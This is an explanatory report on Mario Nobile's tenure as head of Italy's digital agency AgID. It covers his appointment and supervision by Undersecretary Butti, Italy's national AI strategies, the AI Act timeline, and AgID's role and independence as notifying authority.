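# Mario Nobile as head of Italy's digital agency (AgID) and his public positions on AI governance

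## The director general's office, his appointment and his supervision by Undersecretary Butti, 2023 to 2026

Mario Nobile is an Italian engineer and career civil servant. Since 23 March 2023 he has been director general of the Agency for Digital Italy (Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale, AgID), which coordinates the digitalisation of Italian public administration and sets technical rules for it. In 2025 Italy's AI law made AgID one of the country's two national authorities for artificial intelligence, alongside the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), so his views on AI now matter well beyond government IT. He answers to Senator Alessio Butti, undersecretary to the Prime Minister's office for technological innovation and digital transition. Butti chose him in 2023, renewed his appointment in 2026 and agrees the agency's objectives with him.

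### What AgID does and what its director decides

The government created AgID by decree-law in June 2012. Its statute, which the Prime Minister's office issued in *Approvazione dello Statuto dell'Agenzia per l'Italia digitale* (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2014), requires it to pursue the highest possible use of digital technology in public offices and in their dealings with citizens and firms. In practice, AgID writes the technical rules and guidelines that let the systems of ministries, regions and municipalities work together. It also prepares and monitors the Three-Year Plan (Piano triennale) for information technology in public administration, which the government approves by decree.

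Some of AgID's work is oversight. The *PIAO*, its plan of activities and organisation for 2026 to 2028, lists among AgID's duties giving technical opinions on whether central government pays a fair price for IT. It also lists supervising the companies that provide digital identities and trust services, with the power to sanction them. AgID is a small body for this work. The 2014 statute set its staff at 130.

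The director general runs the agency and is its legal representative. He makes the management decisions, assigns resources to programmes, appoints senior staff to their posts and manages relations with other administrations in Italy and abroad. He also handles any task that the law or the statute does not give to another body. He drafts the budget, the accounts and the internal regulations, but the Prime Minister, or whoever holds the Prime Minister's powers over the agency, must approve them. He also reports to them twice a year on the agency's work. The statute grants AgID administrative, organisational and financial autonomy but places it under political direction and supervision. The Court of Auditors (Corte dei conti) exercises separate control over the agency.

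The reporting line between the director general and the supervising politician is shorter than it was in 2014, because AgID no longer has a steering committee. The original statute provided for one, with members from several ministries and from regional and local government, to deliberate on the strategic development of public information systems. By 2026 the agency's only organs were the director general and the board of auditors, so no board or committee inside it now sets strategy with him.

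The Department for Digital Transformation ("the Department"), which is easy to confuse with AgID, is part of the Prime Minister's office, and the undersecretary acts through it. AgID treats the Department as its main counterpart for strategic coordination. For example, the two are working to have Italy's version of the digital identity wallet that every EU country must offer ready by 24 December 2026. AgID's role is to regulate, qualify and verify the system.

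The heads of Italy's two AI authorities, AgID and the cybersecurity agency ACN, owe their posts to different people. Governo italiano's *D. L. 14 giugno 2021 n. 82* (2021), the decree-law on cybersecurity, reserves the appointment and removal of ACN's director general to the Prime Minister alone. At AgID the Prime Minister can delegate this power, and on 25 November 2022 Giorgia Meloni delegated her functions concerning the agency to Butti.

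### An engineer from the infrastructure ministry

Nobile came to AgID from a career in transport and public works. According to AgID's *Curriculum vitae of Mario Nobile*, he graduated with honours in civil engineering from the University of Bologna in 1996 and earned a doctorate in transport engineering there in 2011. He worked briefly as a freelance engineer, then on soil protection for the Emilia-Romagna region. He went on to direct an industrial development consortium of 43 municipalities around Fermo, in the Marche, and to manage transport and IT for the provinces of Ascoli Piceno and Fermo. He joined the Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport in 2011 and was the ministry's director general for digitalisation, information and statistical systems from 2015 until the day before he took over AgID.

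His work there included a national digital archive of public works, platforms for monitoring public investment, and technical rules for "smart" roads and for trials of self-driving vehicles. The vehicle trials are the closest work to AI in his CV, which lists publications on subjects ranging from river management to the fracture mechanics of beams. More relevant to his later job, he had been the ministry's contact person for AgID's Three-Year Plan for eight years, starting in 2015.

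### The selection of 2023

The law requires the director general to be chosen through a public selection among people with proven qualifications in technological innovation. Butti opened the selection on 26 January 2023. AgID records that the previous director, Francesco Paorici, was appointed by a decree of 16 January 2020. The notice, the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *Avviso pubblico per la selezione del Direttore Generale dell'Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale*, gave candidates ten days to apply by certified e-mail. They needed a full university degree, experience in technological innovation and in managing innovation processes, a record of leading complex organisations, and knowledge of administrative procedure.

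Eighty people applied. Butti appointed a committee of three experts to examine the profiles, and it passed on the four CVs it judged closest to the criteria in the notice. Butti then appointed Nobile, as AgID announced. He took office on 23 March, eight weeks after the notice, and the Court of Auditors registered the appointment on 3 April.

The selection was partly competitive. It cut the field from eighty to four, and Nobile's years at the ministry closely fit the published requirements. But the notice set no scoring scale or binding ranking. Butti expressly kept his discretion to pick the candidate he thought most suitable, and he could interview the stronger ones if he found it useful. He also named the people who narrowed the field. None of this was irregular, since the law leaves the appointment to the Prime Minister or a delegate. The procedure guaranteed a qualified director and some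 openness, but it gave the director no mandate independent of the politician who chose him.

### The renewal of January 2026

Butti renewed Nobile for a second three-year term by decree on 13 January 2026, about ten weeks before the first term was due to end. The Court of Auditors registered the decree on 13 February, according to a later AgID act. In the decree, Butti cited Nobile's maximum evaluation scores for 2023 and 2024 and the need for continuity in projects under the recovery plan, Italy's EU-funded post-pandemic investment and reform programme. AgID's part in the plan included the accessibility of public websites and the single digital gateway, a common entry point to public services across the EU.

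The maximum scores deserve some caution. The first covers 2023, when Nobile joined in late March and the agency's goals were set late. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *DPCM di approvazione del Piano Triennale 2024 2026 Aggiornamento 2026* (2025) lists the directives that set AgID's priority objectives each year, and the 2023 directive is dated 19 September. If the evaluation rested on those objectives, the agency learned its targets with little more than three months left to meet them, and whoever set them already knew how most of the year had gone. The directives for 2024 and 2025 came earlier in their respective years, in April and March.

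Full marks also seem to be the normal result at AgID. Its plan for 2026 to 2028 lists 100% achievement as both the starting level for each strategic area and the target for each of the three years. When everyone is expected to get the top score, the score cannot distinguish a good director from an adequate one. In June 2026, partly in response to remarks from the body that evaluates its performance, AgID changed how it measures its objectives but kept the objectives themselves. The aim, according to AgID's *PIAO* (2026), was to make them easier to measure and verify. That suggests the earlier indicators could have been better, although it does not show that the scores for 2023 and 2024 were wrong.

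AgID's own report on its 2023 performance cycle offers some evidence that the agency became steadier. The agency described 2023 as finally a "normal" year after a period of organisational turbulence, and mentioned the change of director among the year's events. It said the turbulence had ended around the agency as well as inside it, so the improvement cannot be credited to Nobile alone.

### The convention for 2026 to 2028

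On 28 January 2026, fifteen days after the renewal decree, the undersecretary and the agency signed the convention that governs their relationship in detail. This three-year agreement, updated every year, sets AgID's objectives and the terms of the director general's evaluation. The statute requires such an agreement, so any director of AgID would work under something like it. The director proposes a text by the end of January, and the two sides have ninety days to sign. AgID's *Convenzione triennale per gli esercizi 2014-2016*, which predates the present government, was an agreement of the same kind with the then minister for simplification and public administration.

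The 2026 convention confirms the undersecretary's supervision and requires the agency to keep him informed. It also provides for permanent coordination of public communication between the two sides. This last clause matters most for understanding Nobile's views on AI, because he expresses most of them in interviews and conference speeches. It means that he has agreed not to take a separate public line, though Butti's office does not necessarily clear every sentence.

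The undersecretary also approves AgID's planned budget, which Nobile drafts. This budget combines the basic state grant with any funding from the convention and from agreements with other bodies. The state budget assigns AgID €17,514,805 for 2026 and €52 less in each of the next two years, so the grant stays flat while the agency builds up its new functions as an AI authority. AgID would have little money of its own to expand its AI work faster than the undersecretary wanted.

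AI comes first among the convention's three political priorities, ahead of the digital identity wallet and data governance. Of the thirteen objectives for 2026, four concern AI. In its activity plan AgID divides its AI work between two strategic areas:

- **Applying the rules.** The agency is to analyse the risks of AI and assess its impact. It is also to work out its own role as notifying authority, the national body that assesses, designates and monitors the organisations allowed to certify high-risk AI systems. The legal frame is the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, together with the Italian law of 2025 and the guidelines that the Three-Year Plan calls for.
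- **Developing services and the market.** The agency is to regulate the market of AI suppliers and write guidelines on the proper handling of AI by research centres and Italian companies.

The plan gives AgID, under one director, the rather different jobs of supervising certifiers and promoting AI. It describes the national legal framework for AI, which AgID is to help define, as a "challenging" objective. Much of that framework depends on decisions that the government and the EU have yet to take. Nobile does not control those decisions, but his evaluation depends on the result.

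### How the evaluation works

The director general is scored out of 100 points, with 80 for objectives and 20 for managerial conduct. The thirteen objectives have equal weight, so each is worth about 6.2 points.

If AgID met twelve of its thirteen objectives and missed the other completely, and Nobile received full marks for conduct, he would score 80 × 12/13 = 73.8 points for the objectives and 20 for conduct, or about 93.8 in total. He would then lose 5% of his performance pay, a mild penalty that affects only the variable part of his salary.

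The four AI objectives together carry about 24.6 of the 100 points, so Nobile would still score about 75.4 if the agency missed all four and met everything else. Conduct carries 20 points, more than any three objectives combined, and depends most on the evaluator's judgement. The money is probably too small to shape a senior official's views on AI. The evaluation matters more for his next appointment, since Butti cited the 2023 and 2024 scores when he renewed the contract.

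### Reading Nobile's statements

Nobile speaks in public as an official whose objectives, evaluation and communication all pass through the undersecretary. If he praises a government measure or repeats one of Butti's themes, that is weak evidence of personal conviction, because he would have reason to do so anyway. His silence on a government decision is even weaker evidence. His statements are better evidence of his own views when he goes into technical detail, emphasizes something the undersecretary does not, or makes the same point over several years. The arrangement is also relevant to a dispute over the 2025 law about whether an agency supervised in this way is independent enough to be an AI authority.

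There is no known documented disagreement between Nobile and Butti. The 2026 news coverage that concerns them both contains none, but the question is more open for earlier years, and an official in Nobile's position would normally raise his objections with Butti in private. The coverage does show a division of labour. In June 2026 Nobile was preparing a memorandum on digital cooperation with the Gulf states and other partners, for signature in Riyadh, according to Newsbiella.it's *Nobile* (2026). Under the statute, the director is responsible for such international work, within the political directions he receives. In October Butti set out the government's line on data centres and argued for federated models that would give smaller operators a place, according to the journalist Federica Meta's *Data center, Butti punta sui modelli federati e piccoli operatori* (2026).

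## The national AI strategy, written in 2023 and 2024 and reopened in 2026

A committee of experts wrote Italy's 2024–2026 AI strategy for Butti, though AgID's name is on the cover. AgID hosted the committee's nineteen-member secretariat and supplied four of the members. For the 2026–2028 strategy, Butti put both the committee and its secretariat in the Department. Since 2025, however, the law has required the Department to agree the strategy with AgID.

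### How the strategy was made

On 6 July 2023 the interministerial committee for digital transition decided to revise the AI programme that the previous government had adopted for 2022 to 2024. On 13 October Butti issued a decree creating an expert committee to support him directly in this work. He attended its launch at the foreign press association on 9 November, according to AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023). The committee had fourteen members, and Nobile was not one of them. Its coordinator was Gianluigi Greco, a professor of computer science at the University of Calabria and president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence.

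The October decree placed the secretariat at AgID, and Nobile set out its membership and duties in a *Determinazione direttoriale* of 7 November 2023. The secretariat was to take the committee's minutes, write summaries for Butti and prepare the documents the committee needed. Its members could also speak at committee meetings and propose initiatives. They had until 31 January 2024 to give Butti a final document summing up the committee's work.

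The secretariat therefore had a real part in the writing, but AgID had only four members on it: Roberto Bianca, Giovanni Melardi, Fabio Massimi and Concordio Mugavero. Butti and the Department chose fifteen, including the coordinator, Simone Guanziroli, who could decide which of the other members attended meetings. Nobile had the formal power to add, remove or replace members at any time, but in practice he would have been overruling choices that his own supervisor had sent him four days earlier.

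When the full strategy came out, AgID's *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024) credited the secretariat with helping the committee to organise its work and draft documents. AgID's staff took part in the drafting, but it is unclear which passages, if any, they wrote.

In December 2023 the Conferenza delle Regioni e delle Province autonome (2023), which represents Italy's regional governments, welcomed the committee and asked to contribute to the secretariat's work straight away.

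### Nobile's AI unit inside AgID

Nobile had more control over a second body, a temporary AI unit reporting directly to him, which he set up through an AgID *Determinazione direttoriale* on 20 November 2023. Among other reasons, he cited the negotiating position on the AI Act that the European Parliament had adopted on 14 June 2023. He also cited the precedent of an earlier AgID task force, which had worked on AI from September 2017 and published a white paper in 2018 on the use of AI in public services.

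The unit was to write guidelines on analysing AI risks, regulate the market of AI suppliers, help public offices find useful technology and deal with other regulators in Italy and the EU. Luca Ventura, an AgID manager responsible for the technical protection of services and systems, coordinated fifteen staff, who kept their existing duties and received no extra pay. Nine of them came from the agency's secretariat and coordination office. The unit had no new money, and Nobile could renew its one-year term. AgID's four members of the strategy secretariat all belonged to the unit, so they were helping to write the national strategy while also preparing AgID for the AI Act.

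The unit shows that Nobile was organising the agency around the AI Act before the EU had agreed the final text. It is weaker evidence of a personal agenda, because its main tasks repeat those in the convention that he and Butti had signed on 27 October. AgID's objectives for 2026 still used much the same wording on risk analysis and the supplier market. Either these are permanent duties or the agency had made slow progress on them.

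### What the experts proposed

A ten-point summary of the committee's strategy, AgID (2024), appeared in spring 2024, and the full text, AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026*, followed on 22 July. The committee grouped 24 actions under research, public administration, business and training. It added three "enabling" actions to support the rest: a national register of datasets and AI models, better data networks, and a foundation to run the strategy.

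The strategy described Italy as good at research but weak in adoption. Italy ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, with 3,261, although far behind China, India and the United States. Only 15% of small and medium-sized firms had started an AI pilot project that year. The experts feared that Italy would simply buy foreign systems and put its own interfaces on top. They therefore proposed to fund Italian language models and to set up a special hiring plan for researchers whose temporary posts depended on recovery-plan money. Businesses would get laboratories for industrial applications and help with adopting AI. Training would run from schools to doctorates, with at least 40 grants a year for each of the five branches of the national AI doctorate.

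Six actions concerned public administration:

| Action | What the committee proposed |
|---|---|
| PA.1 | Guidelines on adopting AI, with case studies and minimum standards for each class of application |
| PA.2 | Guidelines on buying AI, to supplement the existing rules for IT purchases |
| PA.3 | Guidelines on building AI applications, favouring platforms developed in Italy |
| PA.4 | National projects to simplify services, for example by filling in forms automatically |
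| PA.5 | Systems for internal work, such as checking draft decisions against the law, after a survey of what offices already use |
| PA.6 | An AI department at the National School of Administration, with courses for serving officials |

The descriptions of these actions do not specify who would write the guidelines. The task would naturally fall to AgID, which ordinarily writes technical guidelines. But the committee gave the powerful new role to the foundation, which would manage the strategy's fund and the register, coordinate the actions and report on progress every year. The committee suggested placing the foundation under the direct control of the Prime Minister's office.

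The chapter on regulators does not name AgID either. The committee wanted a single agency to perform both national functions under the AI Act, supervising AI systems and checking the bodies that certify high-risk ones. The agency would also guide businesses through the overlapping powers of the privacy, competition, communications and financial authorities. The committee argued that it should work closely with ACN, but that the two had to be separate and independent because they would apply different bodies of law and need different expertise. Law 132/2025 departed from this advice by naming both AgID and ACN as AI authorities.

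The government had already settled part of the question. In a conference speech in March 2024, *Intervento di apertura* (2024), the speaker, evidently Butti, said he expected the authority to be an agency rather than an independent authority. It would help carry out the strategy and have powers of supervision and sanction. He also announced plans for a foundation.

The experts' advice against national over-regulation fared better. They wanted Italy to promote the AI Act through guidelines without adding its own layers of regulation. The Italian AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), has a clause ruling out obligations beyond those of the AI Act.

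### What Nobile said about it

The Department and AgID jointly held the March conference in Rome on the 12th, according to AgID's *L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia* (2024). The programme, AgID's *Agenda*, lists Nobile as the first speaker, just before Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner for the internal market. Butti had the introductory report, an afternoon speech and the conclusions. No record of what Nobile told the audience is readily available, so the event is evidence only of his place in the proceedings.

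Nobile's comment on the full text in July survives in AgID's press release. He called AI rules and development crucial for a safe and prosperous future. He praised Italian research for ranking seventh in the world, described Italian businesses as highly competitive globally, and said all this made "fertile ground" for AI in Italy. The experts, however, judged that Italian research still had a rather limited effect on the country's firms, and they ranked Italy last in Europe for AI start-ups.

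He described the strategy at more length in the environmental magazine Ecoscienza (2024), including its plans for more research investment, public-private partnerships and funding to attract talent. He called Italian research extremely lively, dynamic and of recognised international value, repeating the committee's own phrase almost word for word. Both texts present other people's work and contain no proposal that is recognisably his.

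### How much of it happened

The public administration actions led to the most visible follow-up, largely because AgID already had a way to pursue them. According to AgID (2025), the Three-Year Plan turned the strategy's goals for public offices into lines of action on awareness of AI, data, personalised services, automation and prediction. AgID also took on three sets of guidelines that match PA.1, PA.2 and PA.3. By June 2025 it had published a first survey of 120 AI projects in central administrations, which covers at least part of the mapping of existing systems requested in PA.5. AgID's *Piano triennale per l'informatica nella Pubblica Amministrazione 2024-2026, aggiornamento 2025* includes examples for other offices to copy, the kind of case study requested in PA.1, such as the approach to AI of INAIL, the workplace insurance institute.

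These are mostly documents and surveys. They do not show that services improved, and the strategy provides few ways to check. The committee wrote that every action had a numerical target, but the descriptions of the six public administration actions contain none. For this area it proposed to monitor two flagship projects instead, PA.5 and PA.6. The monitoring chapter seems to contain an editing error here. It proposes measuring citizens' access to services under PA.5, which concerns internal efficiency, and the efficiency of procedures under PA.6, which concerns training. Those measures would fit PA.4 and PA.5. Whichever pair was intended, the three sets of guidelines have no measure of success.

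It is unclear how far the government carried out the actions on research, business and training, or whether it ever set up the foundation. When Butti reopened the strategy in 2026, he cited the legal duty to update it. His decree mentions no annual report or assessment by a foundation. This suggests that no monitoring system was working, though it is only indirect evidence, based on the expectation that the decree would have cited one.

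### The update for 2026 to 2028

Butti wrote to the Prime Minister on 10 February 2026 about the need to update the strategy, then asked the ministries of enterprise, universities and defence to nominate members for a new committee. Defence answered last, on 5 May. The next day Butti signed the decree, published by the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, that created the committee of thirteen. Greco is coordinator again, and four other members of the 2023 committee returned. Each of the three ministries has a representative, as does the legal department of the Prime Minister's office.

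Nobile has no seat, as in 2023, but AgID's role in the secretariat has changed. The head of the Department now sets up the secretariat and names its members, who include experts, Department staff and representatives of the two AI authorities, AgID and ACN. AgID will therefore still be represented in the secretariat, which drafts the documents, but Nobile no longer hosts it, writes its rules or has the power to change its membership.

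Article 19 of Law 132/2025 partly offsets this loss. It requires the Department to prepare and update the strategy "d'intesa" (in agreement) with the national AI authorities. The Department must also consult the ministers of enterprise, universities and defence on matters that concern them, but it doesn't need their agreement. The interministerial committee then approves the text at least once every two years. As one of these authorities, AgID therefore has a stronger position under the law than the ministers. The 2026 committee reverses this ranking by giving the ministries seats and the authorities places only in the secretariat.

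AgID gained more than it lost, at least in law. Its control of the 2023 secretariat was largely nominal, since Butti and the Department had picked most of the members. The right to agree the final text could matter much more, because it covers the whole strategy and does not depend on who runs the secretariat. But AgID would have to use that right against the undersecretary who supervises it and evaluates its director. ACN is better placed to hold out for changes, because the Prime Minister appoints its head. If AgID's agreement turns out to be a formality, it will have lost some practical influence in the move to the Department and gained little in return.

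### Nobile's remarks of June 2026

Six weeks after the decree, Nobile spoke about the new strategy in a live broadcast by the news agency Adnkronos from FII Priority Europe, an investment conference in Rome. Adnkronos's *Nobile* (2026) reports that he described 2026 as the year for defining the strategy's substance and said the priority now was adoption in public offices and businesses.

Nobile's emphasis left research and training, two of the four areas of the earlier strategy, in the background. The 2024 experts had already wanted quick results in public administration and business, and had treated research as a longer-term effort. Butti's speech of March 2024 had also begun with the low use of AI in Italian firms and public offices. Nobile's remark fits his agency's work, but it doesn't show that his view differs from Butti's.

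He was more specific about the digital cooperation memorandum he was preparing for signature in Riyadh. At the conference he met Dima Al Yahya, secretary general of the Digital Cooperation Organization, which the story describes as a group of Gulf and other states, including Greece and Cyprus. According to the story's opening, reposted by the news aggregator Zazoom.it (2026), he regards digital cooperation as essential infrastructure for trade and a common framework that can connect different economies.

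Neither project is known to be complete. The strategy committee can work until 31 January 2027, and Butti can reactivate it after that, so finishing the text in 2026 was more a goal than a deadline. It is unclear whether anyone has signed the Riyadh memorandum.

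## The AI Act and AgID's role as notifying authority, 2025 and 2026

As Italy's notifying authority under the AI Act, AgID decides which organisations may certify high-risk AI systems, and it audits and can fine those organisations. The national cybersecurity agency (ACN) is mainly responsible for supervising the systems themselves. Most kinds of high-risk system don't need outside certification, so AgID has a smaller part in enforcing the Act than the title "national AI authority" suggests. Nobile has complained that the EU regulates AI too slowly. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems by 16 months, and Italy gave AgID its detailed powers only in October.

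### Nobile on EU regulation

In an interview for Radar, a Formiche TV programme, Nobile said he was well aware that markets do not regulate themselves and rejected letting the technology run on without any analysis, according to Italpress' *Nobile (AgID) “L’AI Act va accelerato, i mercati non si autoregolano”*. He complained that the EU had conceived the AI Act in 2021 and would fully apply it only in 2026, while the technology kept changing. He argued that regulators who cannot learn about AI and work with it quickly cannot regulate it. Italpress gives no date for the interview, but Nobile spoke of 2026 as still to come.

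Nobile wanted to change both the timing and the method of regulation, and saw room for an approach between a voluntary code of conduct and more binding rules. He did not define this approach. The AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is already something like it, because the code is voluntary but companies can follow it to show that they meet binding obligations. Nobile may have wanted more instruments of this kind, or voluntary codes to replace some of the obligations. The first seems more likely, given what he said about markets.

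In March 2025, Nobile called for simpler EU rules, as well as speed, training and investment, at the cybersecurity conference CyberSEC2025, according to a headline in Key4biz's *Archivio Tag*. The headline does not mention the AI Act, and given the setting he could equally have meant the EU's cybersecurity rules or its digital law as a whole.

"Simpler" rules can also be "faster" if they take less time to write, apply and update. But in 2026 the EU lightened the burden on companies largely by postponing their obligations, so the rules take effect later.

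### The Digital Omnibus and the dates now in force

The Digital Omnibus on AI is the first substantial amendment to the AI Act. The Council of the EU adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It took effect on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply six days later.

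AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) give the following dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, except for provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, and transparency rules for systems generating synthetic content that were already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
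| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have at least one AI sandbox in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI covered by EU product law, such as AI in medical devices |

The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation. The EU kept the general start date, moved other deadlines and added prohibitions.

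Even so, the result is a poor match for what Nobile asked for. He had complained of a five-year gap between the Act's conception and its full application, and by the same count the gap is now seven years, from 2021 to 2028. The Omnibus does contain simplification measures, which were part of what he wanted at CyberSEC2025.

The Omnibus delay helped AgID. Italy's implementing decree, which gave AgID and ACN their detailed powers, took effect on 23 October 2026, almost twelve weeks after the original compliance date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before the two agencies had those powers.

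### How article 20 divides the work

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Italy did so about seven weeks late, in article 20 of Law 132/2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

AgID is the notifying authority and is responsible for promoting innovation and the development of AI. ACN is the market surveillance authority and Italy's single point of contact with the EU. It inspects AI systems and punishes breaches. ACN is also responsible for promoting AI, but only in relation to cybersecurity.

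Other regulators supervise some AI systems. The Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS supervise certain high-risk systems in finance, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The data protection authority (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali) supervises sensitive systems used in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes.

AgID and ACN jointly run the sandboxes, supervised settings where companies can develop and test AI before selling it. They must consult the defence ministry about systems with both civilian and military uses, and the justice ministry about systems for the courts. The two agencies coordinate through a committee in the Prime Minister's office, made up of their directors general and the head of the Department.

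Article 24 gave the government twelve months to turn this outline into detailed rules. The cabinet approved the draft decrees on 10 June 2026, as Meta reported in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti* (2026). The final text, Legislative Decree 179/2026, is dated 7 October, three days before the deadline. According to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, the decree keeps the division of work between AgID and ACN.

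According to the explanatory report in the Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the draft decree lets AgID issue its own implementing provisions and carry out regular and extraordinary audits of certifiers. AgID may fine certifiers that lack independence, assess systems badly or fail to cooperate. The AI Act caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For minor breaches, AgID can instead order the certifier to end the breach or, if it has already ended, publish a statement naming the certifier. Some details of the draft may have changed since, because it had 51 articles and the final decree has 54, as Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026) notes.

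### How notification works

Take a hypothetical Italian company that sells a remote biometric identification system, software that compares faces in camera footage with a database to identify people without their active involvement. Its customers are private firms. AgID never examines this product. It examines the organisation that will certify it, and under the AI Act that procedure has five steps:

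1. A testing organisation established in Italy applies to AgID. It describes the kinds of AI system it wants to assess and attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body, if it has one. Otherwise it must document that it meets the requirements.
2. AgID checks those requirements. The applicant needs competent staff, sound procedures, security for confidential information and liability insurance. It must be independent of the companies it assesses, and it may not design or sell the systems in question or advise on them. The Italian draft allows AgID to use the national accreditation body for this work.
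3. If satisfied, AgID notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relied on other documents.
4. If nobody objects, the organisation can start work as a notified body. The Commission gives it an identification number and includes it in a public list.
5. AgID keeps monitoring it. If an audit finds serious failings, AgID hears the organisation's side and can then restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The organisation pays for these checks.

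The company can now seek its certificate. Under article 43 of the AI Act, a biometrics provider that has fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards may either check its own system or go to a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. Suppose the company tested accuracy by its own method and must therefore go to a notified body.

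The notified body examines the company's quality management and the system's technical documentation. It can ask for the training data and run further tests. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate valid for up to four years. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark with the notified body's number and registers the system in an EU database. From then on, ACN supervises the system on the Italian market.

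A company may choose a notified body from any member state. If AgID were slow to designate Italian ones, the company could use a German or French one. A delay would therefore hurt Italian certifiers more than Italian AI developers, although a small firm might find it harder to deal with a certifier abroad.

If the customer is a police force, Italy's data protection authority takes the place of the notified body, because it is the market surveillance authority for law enforcement. Police forces could well be customers, since a separate decree, Legislative Decree 160/2026, permits real-time biometric identification with a judge's authorisation, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

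### High-risk systems that need no notified body

Biometrics is the exception among stand-alone high-risk systems. The AI Act lists seven other areas:

- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Developers of systems in these areas check their own compliance. A company selling software to rank job applicants, for example, documents that it meets the requirements, signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the product. No certifier is involved, so AgID has no role as notifying authority. ACN may inspect the software later.

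Products such as medical devices go through their sector's existing certification, with the AI requirements added. Some biometric software falls outside the high-risk category, including systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

AgID's decisions will matter a great deal for a small group of products, but it will influence the rest of the AI market mainly through guidelines, sandboxes and promotion.

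### The dispute over independence

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". AgID answers to Butti, a member of the government, and is also supposed to promote AI while supervising the bodies that certify it. Its targets for this promotion, given on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of its website, are 150 AI innovation projects launched for 2025 and 400 for 2026.

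The coordination committee gives the government another way to influence AgID and ACN. The head of Butti's Department holds one of the committee's three permanent seats. Under the draft decree, the committee may give common directions for the guidelines that the two agencies issue. It also sets the general policy of the national sandbox and the order in which companies are selected.

The legal case against AgID is weaker than these facts might suggest. The AI Act lets each country decide what kind of body its authority should be and does not specify who appoints its head. EU data protection law is much stricter. It requires privacy regulators to have "complete independence" and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. The AI Act applies a comparable standard to the authorities that supervise AI in policing, migration and justice, and Italy gave that work to the data protection authority.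 AgID can probably satisfy article 70 as long as nobody tells it which certifiers to approve, but article 20 of the Italian law does not ban such instructions.

Promoting AI does not clearly break the AI Act's rules for AgID. The Act forbids conflicts of interest between a notifying authority and the certifiers it assesses, and bars the authority from selling consultancy, but it does not forbid the authority to encourage the use of AI. The practical danger is that AgID approves a weak certifier because it wants Italian companies to get to market. The Commission and the other member states can object to a designation, and they have good reason to look closely because certificates from an Italian body are valid across the EU.

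Butti publicly supported an agency in March 2024. That same month, the data protection authority proposed itself for the role, telling Parliament and the government that it had the necessary competence and independence.

The European Commission gave an opinion on the Italian bill later in 2024. Burelli, citing the record of a Chamber of Deputies sitting that November, reports that the opinion concerned articles 5(1)(d) and 23. In the final law, article 5(1)(d) allows public buyers to favour AI suppliers that keep strategic data in Italy. Article 23 of the bill was about labelling AI-generated content. Neither provision dealt with the choice of authorities, but Burelli's second-hand account is too brief to show that the Commission was content with AgID.

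The opposition Democratic Party voted against the bill when the Chamber of Deputies passed it by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions. The title of the party's dossier, Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), lists its objections as missing resources, weak protection for workers and poor security for sensitive data. The objection about resources is indirectly relevant to independence, because an understaffed agency depends more on the government that funds it.

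A speaker defending the bill in the Senate on 17 September 2025 said that article 20 preserved the powers of the data protection and communications authorities (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). This addresses the fear that AgID and ACN would take over the work of independent regulators, but not the objection to AgID's own position.

Large technology companies seem comfortable with the arrangement. The American Chamber of Commerce in Italy's *Semplificare l'innovazione*, from a committee that includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, supports coordination between AgID and ACN under the government's direction and would defer the idea of a single national authority. The main risk it identifies is that regulators will interpret the rules differently, and it calls for a permanent channel for technical consultation with industry. Companies that may have to comply with the rules have an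 interest in regulators who consult them, so their support is not evidence that AgID is independent.

### What was in place by December 2026

By early December 2026 the legal framework was complete in outline. The government had hurried its last stages. When it sent the draft decree to the Senate on 3 July, the minister for relations with Parliament asked for urgent examination even though several opinions were missing, including those of the data protection authority, ACN and AgID. Nobile's agency had not yet given its formal opinion on the rules that define its powers, although it may have helped prepare them informally.

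The decree took effect on 23 October, but much of the system depends on further acts. AgID has to define its procedures for assessing and designating certifiers, and the draft also required it to write an internal regulation on how it imposes fines on them. If the usual rule for AgID's internal regulations applies, Butti will have to approve that regulation. It is unclear how many of these acts AgID has adopted, or whether it has designated any notified bodies under the AI Act.

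The sandbox needs joint decrees from Nobile and the head of ACN on who can enter and how it works. The draft provides for an operational group, with equal numbers from each agency, to screen applications, select projects and monitor the tests. Its members receive no extra pay. Small firms and start-ups have priority, and the Prime Minister can create further sandboxes for particular sectors or regions. Italy must have the national sandbox running by August 2027.

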